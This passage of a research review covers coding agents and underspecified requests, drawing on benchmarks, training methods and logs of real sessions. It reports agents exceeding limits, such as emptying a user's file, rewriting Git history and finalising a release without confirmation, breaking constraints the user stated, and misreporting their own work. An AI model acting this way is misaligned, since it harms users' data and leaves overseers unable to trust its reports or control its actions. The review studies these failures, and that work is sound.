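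Huang and colleagues kept the original limits so that they could judge all seven versions by the same standard. That makes sense for measuring what happens to a user who forgets to mention a limit, because the violation matters to the user whoever is to blame. They advise users to state constraints first, since agents seldom ask about them. They also advise developers of harnesses not to treat the availability of an action as evidence that the agent is allowed to take it.

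The result is much less suitable for judging how well agents infer reasonable limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a narrower change, giving Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Without that statement, the share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The increase was between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every model compared this way.

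Agents without a stated limit overstepped in a minority of runs, while agents in AM-Bench violated the hidden limits in 95.3% of runs. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the invitations to overstep in AM-Bench's prompts and tool descriptions probably explain some of the difference. Both experiments support telling agents their limits. In AM-Bench, agents complied in 98.7% of the runs with complete instructions.

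Qu and colleagues also conclude that stating the limits in every test can make an agent look safer than it would be with an ordinary user. The agent may stay in scope because it follows an explicit sentence about what it may touch, without working out any boundary from the task, and an ordinary user is unlikely to write such a sentence every time.

### The same model in different harnesses

The harness can change how often a model asks the user a question. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness but in only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped with a plan or dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that the model asks more in Codex because that harness gives it an explicit way to do so. They didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

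Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode but overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%. It also acted less in Codex, but mainly the correct actions became rarer, with safe successes in 15.5% of runs compared with 25.3% in OpenCode. A higher rate of questions is therefore not enough to show that a harness is safer. The questions also have to come up in the runs where the agent would otherwise make a mistake.

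Huang and colleagues found that, averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three harnesses, which included Codex. Without NullClaw, the models differed from one another more than the harnesses did, so the experiment is not good evidence that the choice of harness generally matters more than the choice of model.

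The effect also depended on which model was paired with which harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 10.5% of runs in NullClaw and 19.4% in OpenClaw. A developer who changes a harness to encourage questions would have to test it with each model, since a change that makes one model ask more often could make another ask less.

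Other evidence links consultation to fewer violations. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within their permissions, agents exceeded them in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the runs in which they didn't. Across 24 combinations of harness and model setting, those that asked more tended to overstep less, with a correlation of −0.57. Asking may have prevented violations, or more cautious agents may have both asked more and overstepped less.

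The same uncertainty affects a comparison in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the experiment by Qu and colleagues. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions substantially more often than OpenHands, which the survey classifies as a harness that asks whether to continue. OpenHands may have taken fewer such actions because it asks, but the products also differ in many other ways.

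### Harmless requests that led to harm

Newer models also cause damage while completing ordinary requests. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) call it *harmful success* when an agent does what the user asked but also causes a specific harm the user didn't ask for. They use one program to test the finished work and another to test for the harm.

One request was to add the contents of `file2.txt` to `file1.txt` and renumber the lines. The user wanted to be able to run the script repeatedly without adding the same content again. An agent met this requirement with two commands:

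`cat file2.txt >> file1.txt`

`: > file2.txt`

The first command copies the text from `file2.txt`, and the second empties that file. The next run has nothing to add, so the script works as requested. The user had named both files and described the result correctly, but she hadn't said that `file2.txt` should keep its contents, probably because she never imagined that the script would erase them.

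In another case, a user wanted teammates to have no access problems. The agent gave everyone on the machine permission to change the script and its log files. "Access" could have meant permission to read or run the files, but the agent chose a much broader meaning.

Chen and colleagues tested four models on 150 such tasks.

| Model | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
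| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Chen and colleagues searched for requests that lead to harm, so users should not expect these rates in everyday work. They started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks and had a language model make small changes to the wording, either leaving something out or giving the agent more discretion. An older or smaller agent then tried each new version. The researchers kept a version only if this agent completed the task and caused the harm, and allowed up to five attempts at finding one. From the resulting 1,046 cases, they selected the 150 that two judge models rated highest.

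The four models in the table were not used in this search, so their results show that stronger models still make many of the same mistakes. This partly answers the objection that UnderSpecBench tested only smaller models. The results don't show that the newer models are as dangerous as the older ones, because each case was selected only if an older agent had failed it at least once.

Three human reviewers examined a sample of 25 cases from the benchmark and judged 84% valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm was outside what the user wanted, and the test detected it correctly. Agreement among the reviewers was only moderate, which is understandable because they had to decide what a user would reasonably expect. The benchmark may miss some harms, since each case tests for just one and checks only the final state of the system. For example, it would not count a file that an agent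 exposed for a minute and then protected again.

If an agent stopped working without submitting its solution, the experiment's harness sent it a message to proceed using its best judgement. An agent that paused to ask whether it could empty `file2.txt` would have received that message instead of an answer.

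## Training and arranging agents to ask better questions

In these experiments, agents often guessed when they could have asked, and they rarely asked about limits on the work. This may be partly because of how developers train them. Many coding models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming, the score usually depends on whether the finished code passes its tests. Asking a good question doesn't raise the score by itself, and if nobody is there to answer it, the attempt fails.

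One instruction in ClarEval used the vague word "organize" for a list. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5-Coder asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the list by ID in ascending order without asking. Suppose a model in training makes four attempts at this task with no user available, and the tests expect ascending order. One attempt guesses ascending order and scores 1, two guess descending order and score 0, and the fourth asks and also scores 0. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each score with the group's average, here 0.25, and makes attempts above it more likely and attempts below it less likely. It therefore reinforces the lucky guess and discourages the question as much as the wrong guesses.

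This may explain how commercial agents behave, but that is conjecture. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) describes current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution", which is plausible, but AI companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to check. A direct test would be to train the same coding agent with and without someone to answer its questions, and compare how often it asks.

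*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks where it could ask a simulated user questions. The model's travel-planning score rose from 26.7% to 42.3%, but its accuracy at judging whether an instruction needed a clarifying question hardly changed, from 65.7% to 66.1%. Rewarding results improved the model's work but did little to teach it when to ask, even though asking could improve those results.

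The quickest remedy is to change the prompt. Scale AI told agents that they must ask questions and would fail the task if they didn't, and gave them less freedom to settle doubts themselves. Codex went from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 7.3% to 53.3%, so it could evidently ask useful questions all along. The same wording had much less effect on Claude Code, which asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12.0%. These success rates don't measure how many of the extra questions were unnecessary.

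### A second agent that looks for gaps

Edwards and Schuster divided the work between two agents without changing the underlying models. The Main Agent explores the project and edits the code. The Intent Agent monitors the record of the Main Agent's actions for signs that the request is missing information. When it detects a gap, the system asks the user and continues with the answer. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) had already separated detection from coding in a simpler way. Its classifier judges whether a prompt is clear, and if it isn't, a second model writes questions before the assistant produces any code. The Intent Agent can also raise gaps that appear midway through the work.

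The tests used issues from SWE-bench Verified with details missing, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues had done in Ambig-SWE. The blog article *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) gives these resolve rates from the paper's June revision:

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Incomplete issue, no questions | 54.8% | – |
| Incomplete issue, one agent that may ask | 61.2% | 61.6% |
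| Incomplete issue, Main Agent and Intent Agent | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.4% | 72.8% |

With Claude, the two agents together closed 94% of the gap between the first and last rows, while the single agent closed 41%. A comment on the paper's first version lists a slightly higher result for the full issue, 70.8%, which hardly changes the comparison.

The two-agent system with Claude asked questions on 68.8% of the tasks, averaging 3.06 questions on each of those. It resolved 66.0% of the tasks where it asked, and the reported rates imply that an agent that couldn't ask resolved about 44% of the same tasks. The two-agent system resolved 76.9% of the tasks where it didn't ask, almost the same as the 77.6% for the agent that couldn't ask. The blog article concludes that Claude recognised which tasks needed no clarification. That is likely but not certain, because answers might have raised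 the success rate on those tasks too.

Over 500 issues, these figures come to about 1,050 questions and 73 additional solved tasks, or roughly 14 questions per additional task solved. Kimi K2.6 asked far more questions (on 87% of tasks, with 8.71 questions per task) but had the same resolve rate.

The timing of the questions may explain part of the gain. The single agent with Claude asked 43.9% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already settled on an approach. The two-agent system asked 41.8% early and 43.4% in the middle. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of dividing the roles from that of asking earlier.

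### Counting unnecessary questions

A resolve rate gives no credit to an agent for sparing the user a pointless question. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, measured this with a benchmark of 419 incomplete programming requirements and 80 complete ones. Each incomplete requirement comes with a list of the questions an agent should ask. They used three measures:

precision = questions that match a new item on the list / all questions asked

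recall = items on the list that the agent asked about / all items on the list

false-positive rate = complete tasks on which the agent asked anything / all complete tasks

Suppose the list for the staging database has three items: which database the developer means, whether a backup exists, and whether she wants a report first. If an agent asks four questions and two of them match items on the list, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. Fang and colleagues combine these scores into F1, the harmonic mean, which is 57% here.

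Edwards and Schuster's arrangement did only slightly better than an ordinary prompt when tested with four models on tasks that call for a single program. Average recall rose from 19.3% to 23.6% and F1 from 25.3% to 27.3%, but precision fell from 41.6% to 33.0%. The arrangement found a few more gaps, but a larger share of its questions were unnecessary. The gain was much smaller than on SWE-bench, possibly because the Intent Agent has little record of work to follow in single-program tasks.

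Fang and colleagues' own method, CONTRA, checks whether the answer to a question would change the code. For each possible question, it generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs consistently produce different outputs for at least one input. This applies the decision-theory principle that a question is worthless if no answer could change the decision. CONTRA raised average precision to 45.4% and recall to 38.0%, so it still missed more than 60% of the listed questions.

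Because the measures depend on the list, a sensible question that isn't on it lowers precision. Every listed item also has equal weight, so asking about the backup counts no more than asking about the report.

### CLARITI: rewarding questions that matter and that users can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a separate model, CLARITI, to write the questions. It has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It reads an incomplete bug report and writes all its questions at once. A coding agent then receives the answers and starts work.

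The researchers first had to find out which information matters. They sorted what was missing from 112 poorly specified issues into six categories, including error information, expected behaviour and the steps for reproducing a problem. They then removed one to three categories from issues in SWE-bench Verified and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated each category's contribution with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one category over different combinations of the others. Error information had the highest value at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098, while expected behaviour had only 0.057. The ranking is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

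They also needed to know which questions users can answer. They counted a question as answerable if the answer was in the full issue but not in the shortened one. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could copy, run or see on the screen.

CLARITI's reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores:

r = ¼ (r_new + r_diverse + r_answerable + r_relevant)

The examples in this table are adapted from the paper.

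| Quality | How the score works | A good question | A poor question |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| New | Share of questions that the report doesn't already answer | Which Python version do you use? (The report doesn't mention it.) | What exit code does the build return? (The report gives it.) |
| Diverse | Share of questions that don't closely resemble others, including those for other issues | Can you give an example that uses Python role highlighting? | How can I reproduce the problem? |
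| Answerable | Share of questions that the full issue answers | Can you share the stack trace? | In what order does the middleware run internally? |
| Relevant | Average weight of the categories the questions address | Can you share screenshots of the correct and incorrect output? | Which outside document describes this feature? |

The training applies these tests in order and gives zero reward to a set of questions that fails any of them. The order matters because users can easily answer questions about information already in the report. Without the first test, CLARITI could score highly for answerability without obtaining any new information.

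The reward never depends on running the coding agent, which would take too long for every set of questions. The weights for relevance stand in for success, and error information has the highest, 0.340. On 250 issues that the researchers kept for the final test, the results were as follows:

| Who wrote the questions | Questions per issue | Issues resolved |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Nobody | – | 22.4% |
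| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full issue | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by three issues, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI needed 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26.4% were about error information, compared with 10.2% of GPT-5's. CLARITI asked nothing about one issue for which GPT-5's questions were all unanswerable and GPT-5 nano's were all redundant.

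Only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, roughly one per issue, and GPT-5's share was nearly the same. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, the success rate fell to 24.4%, and they concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's prompt. But something else must have contributed to the drop, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano resolved 29.6% of the issues with a share of 33.9%.

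Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often omit isn't the most useful, but their text and table give different figures for what is missing. In the text, 65% of the 112 issues lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information. In the table, these figures are reversed. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, which removes much of the mismatch they describe.

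### CLEAT: learning what a question is worth to a particular agent

CLARITI's weights come from one coding agent, and another agent might get more or less out of the same answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the value of a question for the agent they are training, and update the estimate as the agent improves. They define the value as

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far and z is a piece of information the agent could ask for, such as a budget. Q is the average result if the agent first asks about z and then continues. V is the average result if it continues as normal, which may include asking questions. The ordinary value of information assumes that whoever gets the answer uses it in the best possible way, but g is zero if the agent ignores the answer and negative if the answer misleads it.

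The result of each run is

U = R − Σ c(z)

where R is the score for the task and the sum adds up the costs c(z) of the questions.

To estimate g, the system lets the agent continue several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal. Normally it runs two continuations without a prescribed question, two that begin with a promising question, and one that begins with a different question. If both runs with the promising question succeed and only one of the two without it does, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A small additional model, the *controller*, learns to predict such estimates from the conversation by minimising the average of

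(f(h, z) − ĝ(h, z))²

where f is its prediction and ĝ is the estimate. The same runs train the agent to choose questions and use the answers in ways that increase U. After training, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. Otherwise, the agent carries on by itself.

This differs from rewarding an agent for learning as much as possible about the user, which *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for tasks such as booking services. Such a reward could also favour asking which airline the user prefers when both suitable flights are with the same airline.

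On IN3, a benchmark of vague and complete instructions, the trained agent asked about 85.6% of the vague ones. It correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time, up from 65.7% before training. An agent that always asked would score 100% on the first measure, but the second also counts needless questions about complete instructions as errors. Because the agent's overall accuracy was lower than its rate on vague instructions, it must have asked needlessly about more than 16% of the complete ones. Its exchanges recovered 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance.

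None of CLEAT's four benchmarks is a coding benchmark. UserGym involves travel planning, puzzles and guessing games, τ²-Bench covers customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms, and AskBench consists of questions with missing facts or false premises. IN3 covers general requests, a few of which involve code. One of these requests asked for a Python script to calculate an average from a table, without specifying the column. The untrained model always used the first column, while the trained model wrote a script that let the user choose. Making the column a setting removed the need to ask about it, and a coding agent can often do the same when a preference is easy to leave open.

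### When they ask, what they ask and what a question costs

| | When it asks | What it asks about | What a question costs in training |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Ask or Assume | During the work | Gaps that the Intent Agent detects | Nothing, as there is no training |
| CLARITI | Once, before the work | Details missing from a bug report | No fixed cost, but poor questions lower the reward |
| CLEAT | Whenever the task allows another exchange | The item with the highest predicted value | c(z), which is zero unless the benchmark sets a cost |

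None of these methods includes a realistic estimate of the user's time. CLARITI's scores are shares and averages, so a longer list of equally good questions would earn the same reward. CLEAT can account for the user's time through c(z), but with c(z) at zero, the controller would interrupt a developer for five minutes to gain a tiny improvement. Some of its benchmarks limit the number of turns, which indirectly discourages questions. A company could set c(z) higher for its own developers, though it would have to decide how many minutes a successful task is worth.

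The methods also focus on facts an agent needs to finish the task. In the evaluations of Ask or Assume and CLARITI, an agent succeeds if its patch passes the project's tests. CLARITI's category of implementation details includes limits on how to write the fix, but not which data or systems the agent must leave alone. If CLARITI asked whether the coding agent may delete old log files, its training would probably treat the question as unanswerable, since bug reports seldom mention such permissions. CONTRA has a similar limitation because it discards a question when both answers lead to programs with the same output, even if one program also overwrites the user's original file.

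CLEAT could cover such limits in principle. If U included a large penalty for deleting the billing tables, a question that prevented the deletion would have a high value. But the controller can choose only from a list of candidates, and for tasks with missing information, that list comes from a prompt for details that "would help complete the task". An agent can delete a database without knowing whether a backup exists, so the list may not include a question about the backup. No published result shows that any of these methods would make agents ask about missing limits more often.

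The published results all come from benchmarks, not sessions with real developers. CLARITI's simulated user took its answers from the full issue, and CLEAT's was another language model. A real person who reports a bug may have lost the error message or may remember something the issue never mentioned, so CLARITI's training may not reflect what people can answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge another obstacle, which is that CLEAT has to replay the same conversation several times with the same user goal. This is possible with a simulated user, but a real developer would remember the earlier questions.

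## What logs of real coding sessions show

The experiments on asking used simulated users and tasks chosen by researchers. Logs of real sessions record what happened when developers gave agents work on their own projects, and how the developers reacted when the agent got something wrong.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. (This Tang is not the Tang of the planning experiments.) Of the sessions, 14,789 come from public repositories whose owners use SpecStory, a program that saves conversations with an agent as text files. The other 5,785 come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of sessions that developers recorded with another program, Entire.io. About 12,200 of the sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 used command-line agents, mostly Claude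 Code.

### How the researchers found and checked the episodes

Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer then objected or corrected it. They used GPT-5.4 to read each session as a whole, because an objection may only make sense alongside an earlier instruction. The model described each episode and quoted the supporting messages.

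This gave 29,896 records, many of them wrong. In a sample of 100, the researchers found that the model sometimes flagged agent behaviour as a problem when it hadn't bothered the developer, or relied on facts about the project that weren't in the log. So they had the model recheck the records and reject those that the quotations didn't support. It rejected 46%, which left 16,118 episodes.

Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. They also rated how completely the records covered 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. GPT-5.4 then labelled the form, cause and damage of every episode. In a sample of 100, its labels matched the experts' final labels 84% of the time for form, 72% for cause and 64% for the severity of the damage. The experts had initially agreed on only 65% of causes, so the figures on causes are rougher than those on forms.

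The second pass also rejected any claim that the agent should have asked first, unless the developer had expressed that preference. If an agent silently guessed which staging database to delete, the case would therefore count only if the developer complained about the result.

### Misread requests and broken limits

| What the agent did | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
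| Broke a constraint the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a faulty command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

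The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of the episodes had more than one form.

Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misread requests, or about 12% of all episodes, to an underspecified instruction. In one of these, a developer asked "could we paginate?" about a page of popular memes. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Both designs are reasonable readings of "paginate", and a short question with two options would probably have shown which one the developer wanted.

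Other wrong assumptions concerned facts that the agent could have looked up. In 11.11% of episodes, the agent acted before it had gathered enough information about the project. For example, one agent wrote a test for a function that interprets years and expected it to return 1961, when it returned 1936. The agent could have learned this by reading the code, without asking the developer.

When agents went beyond the request, they often treated a question as permission to change something. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. Agents also added unrequested infrastructure to narrow tasks. In 39.29% of the episodes in which an agent went beyond the request, it had also misread what the developer wanted. About 33% of all episodes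 involved a misread request, an action beyond the request, or both.

That is still fewer than the 38.33% in which the agent broke a constraint that the developer had stated. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of these violations to a failure to follow a clear instruction. In one, the developer wanted a minimal change to let a single database column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. A clarifying question would have helped little, since the developer had already given the answer.

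Some developers had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and it kept asking even after they repeatedly objected. In those sessions the questions broke that instruction, so an agent trained to ask more often could have broken it more often. The study doesn't give a separate count of these cases.

Stated and unstated constraints are sometimes hard to tell apart. One episode in the "stated" category began when a developer asked for passwordless login and the agent's changes destroyed existing user accounts. According to the episode's description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible. The developer's angry reply made the limit plain, but a question before the first change might have helped. If the category contains many such cases, questions could have prevented more of these violations than the "stated" label suggests.

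Broken constraints are the most common complaint in real use, even though agents complied with 98.7% of fully stated tasks in AM-Bench. The AM-Bench figure measures compliance, whereas Tang and colleagues counted complaints, and developers are probably more likely to complain when an agent ignores something they explicitly said. Nobody counted how many stated constraints the agents obeyed in the real sessions. Those sessions can also run to dozens of messages, which gives an agent more opportunities to disregard an early instruction.

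### What the episodes cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only time or trust, for instance by explaining a request again or checking a false report of success. Another 8.44% caused easily reversible damage to the code or another system. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one in every 1,900 sessions. In most of the 11, the agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority. One agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted the developer's uncommitted work.

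Even a few serious accidents could account for a significant share of the total time lost. If an ordinary correction takes five minutes and a serious accident takes a 40-hour week, both invented figures, the 14,587 ordinary episodes would take about 1,200 hours in total and the 11 serious ones 440.

The count of 11 is also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 was less accurate on severity than on any other label. Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8 and report only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes with both models. If the true share were close to 2%, there would be about 320 serious accidents, and at a week each they would take far more time than all the ordinary corrections combined. The logs therefore show that most wrong assumptions take little time to fix, but not whether the minor ones or the rare serious ones take more of developers'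 time overall.

Tang and colleagues also found that 91.49% of the visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back, and that agents corrected themselves in only 2.99%. They take this as a sign that safety currently depends on developers watching. That is a reasonable inference, but the method favours it because an agent that noticed its mistake before the developer objected would usually not have been counted as an episode. A resolution is also visible in only 9.33% of episodes, partly because people report failures more readily than they confirm that something now works.

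### Editors, the command line and changes over time

Editor sessions had 0.132 episodes per developer message, compared with 0.051 on the command line. Underspecified instructions caused 17.65% of episodes in editors and 11.15% on the command line. Developers who work in an editor tend to collaborate with the agent in small steps, which may lead them to write short requests and correct the results.

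Damage by command-line agents extended beyond the code more often than damage by agents in editors. Of the damaging episodes on the command line, 7.82% affected an outside system, such as a cloud service, compared with 1.60% in editors. Another 31.03% affected the wider state of the project, for example when work was saved to the wrong branch, compared with 12.70% in editors. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because command-line agents more often deploy software, manage versions and call outside services.

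The editor and command-line groups used different agents for different work, so these comparisons don't show that moving an agent from an editor to the command line would make it break more rules. When the researchers compared SpecStory sessions alone, command-line agents still broke stated constraints more often (44.75% of episodes compared with 32.26%), so the difference doesn't come only from combining two datasets.

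From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per 1,000 user messages fell by about eight each month. Better models probably explain part of the decline, but the growing share of command-line sessions, which have fewer episodes per message, would also lower the average. In both editors and command-line sessions, faulty code, wrong diagnoses and actions beyond the request became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and inaccurate reports became a larger one. Misread intent showed no consistent trend. Because the overall rate fell, the larger share for broken constraints doesn't necessarily mean that agents broke them more often.

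Trouble also tended to recur from one session to the next. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing one, compared with 33.6% after a session without any. The agent may have started the new session without the earlier corrections, but the difference may also arise because some projects are harder and some developers complain more.

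### How often users push back

Baumann and colleagues have since expanded SWE-chat. Its September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%. Tang and colleagues cite 5% for interruptions and 41% for pushback because they used the first release, which had 6,000 sessions.

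Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of turns, while Tang and colleagues found one episode per 20 messages on the command line. The figures differ mostly because the researchers counted different things. Baumann and colleagues counted any message in which the developer corrects the agent, rejects its work, reports that something is broken or has a change of mind. Five messages reporting the same bug would be five instances of pushback but perhaps one episode. Tang and colleagues also discarded almost half of their candidates for lack of evidence. The 45.7% is approximate, because the small model's pushback labels matched those of human reviewers on only 79% of a test sample.

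Developers often specify a task partly by pushing back on what the agent produces. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 11,579 editor sessions, found that developers rarely described the whole task at the start and added requirements as they saw the agent's work. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observed a similar pattern in conversation, where people give a rough description and quickly repair it. This approach works well when mistakes are easy to see and reverse.

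More clarifying questions wouldn't remove all of this friction, because an agent can stray from a request that is already complete. In one SWE-chat session, a user asked the agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, but the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the original request word for word.

### How often agents ask

In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 500,000 interactive sessions, found instead that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The difference grew with the complexity of the task, and Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

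The two studies roughly agree about interruptions. Anthropic reports that people with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. The studies disagree about how often Claude asks questions, which Baumann and colleagues call surprising. Their example of a clarification request uses Claude Code's question tool, so they may have counted only uses of that tool. Anthropic had Claude infer from the conversation why it had stopped, which could also count questions in ordinary closing messages. Open-source developers who publish their logs may also give Claude different tasks than its average user does. The studies' different dates are a less likely explanation, because the rate of questions in SWE-chat stayed fairly steady from January to September 2026.

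Anthropic also grouped the reasons for stops and interruptions. This table gives the five most common of each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| To let the user choose between possible approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical facts it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other details for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was stuck, too slow or doing too much | 17% |
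| To clear up a request that was vague or incomplete | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help they had | 7% |
| To ask for a password, token or access it didn't have | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly a third of interruptions gave Claude information that it lacked or had got wrong, while only 5% changed the requirements. This suggests that users interrupted much more often to fill gaps than because they had changed their minds. However, Anthropic counts missing context and corrections of ordinary mistakes together.

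Asking more questions on complex tasks is consistent with the value-of-information rule if those tasks involve more uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. Claude also produced the classifications, and the researchers could not check them against the conversations because of privacy rules. Anthropic is reporting favourable results about its own product, which calls for some extra caution, although it published the main objections itself.

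Users seem especially likely to interrupt the agent when it presents a finished plan. The tool call that does this was the last one in 14.7% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat, but it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that many users redirect the agent just before it starts to change code. At that point, a wrong assumption is visible in the plan but has not yet done any harm.

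Agents also settle many details without asking the user or drawing a complaint. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, separates decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it. On average, people made about 70% of the first kind, and Claude made about 80% of the second, including which files to change and which commands to run. Each user message led to around 10 actions. Most of these choices must have been acceptable or unimportant, since a developer who wanted to make all of them would have little reason to use an agent. But choosing which database a command deletes is also a decision about how to do the work, and the developer may not realise that the agent is making it.

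### What the logs leave out

Developers often deal with an agent's mistake without mentioning it. They may edit the code by hand, press undo or close the session. Tang and colleagues couldn't count these cases. They expect minor coding errors to be missing from their counts more often than broken constraints, which tend to provoke a complaint. SWE-chat gives some idea of how much goes unmentioned. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced was in the version the developer saved, and developers had chosen to leave out most of the rest. The logs don't show how much of the omitted code was based on a wrong assumption.

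The worst sessions may be missing from the logs, because Entire.io publishes a session only when it is linked to saved code. If a user abandons everything the agent did, the log never appears. Baumann and colleagues estimate that if such sessions made up 10% of the total and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 65.9 out of 100.

Private company projects are absent too. In *Programming by Chat*, which drew on the same kind of SpecStory files, 67.3% of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median project had been active on four days. Few such projects are likely to have paying customers, a shared staging server or another team's nightly tests. The 11 episodes could understate how common serious accidents are in companies, where a mistake can affect more people, or overstate it, because companies often restrict what an agent can access.

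Some mistakes go unnoticed during the session. If an agent deletes `staging_old` assuming a backup exists, the log looks the same whether or not there is one. A missing backup is discovered only when somebody needs the data. By then the session is over, and any complaint may go to a colleague instead of the agent. A study that relies on user pushback to find bad guesses will miss dangerous ones that happened to turn out well and those whose consequences appeared months later.

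A log records what developers typed, not what they had in mind. The developer who asked for pagination never mentioned wanting buttons, so the researchers inferred it from the complaint that followed. They couldn't determine the cause in 26.85% of all episodes. The exported conversations can also leave out the agent's commands and file edits, so a reader often can't tell whether the agent looked for the missing fact before guessing.

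## Studies of developers working with questions and plans

Researchers have surveyed developers about whether they would have welcomed a question before an agent went wrong, which can't be determined from session logs. They have also given people tools that raise open points before or during the work.

### When developers want an agent to pause

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The second preference depends on the stakes and applies even when the agent has no doubts. Agents may not check in before such changes on their own, since mentioning production made almost no difference to how often they acted in UnderSpecBench.

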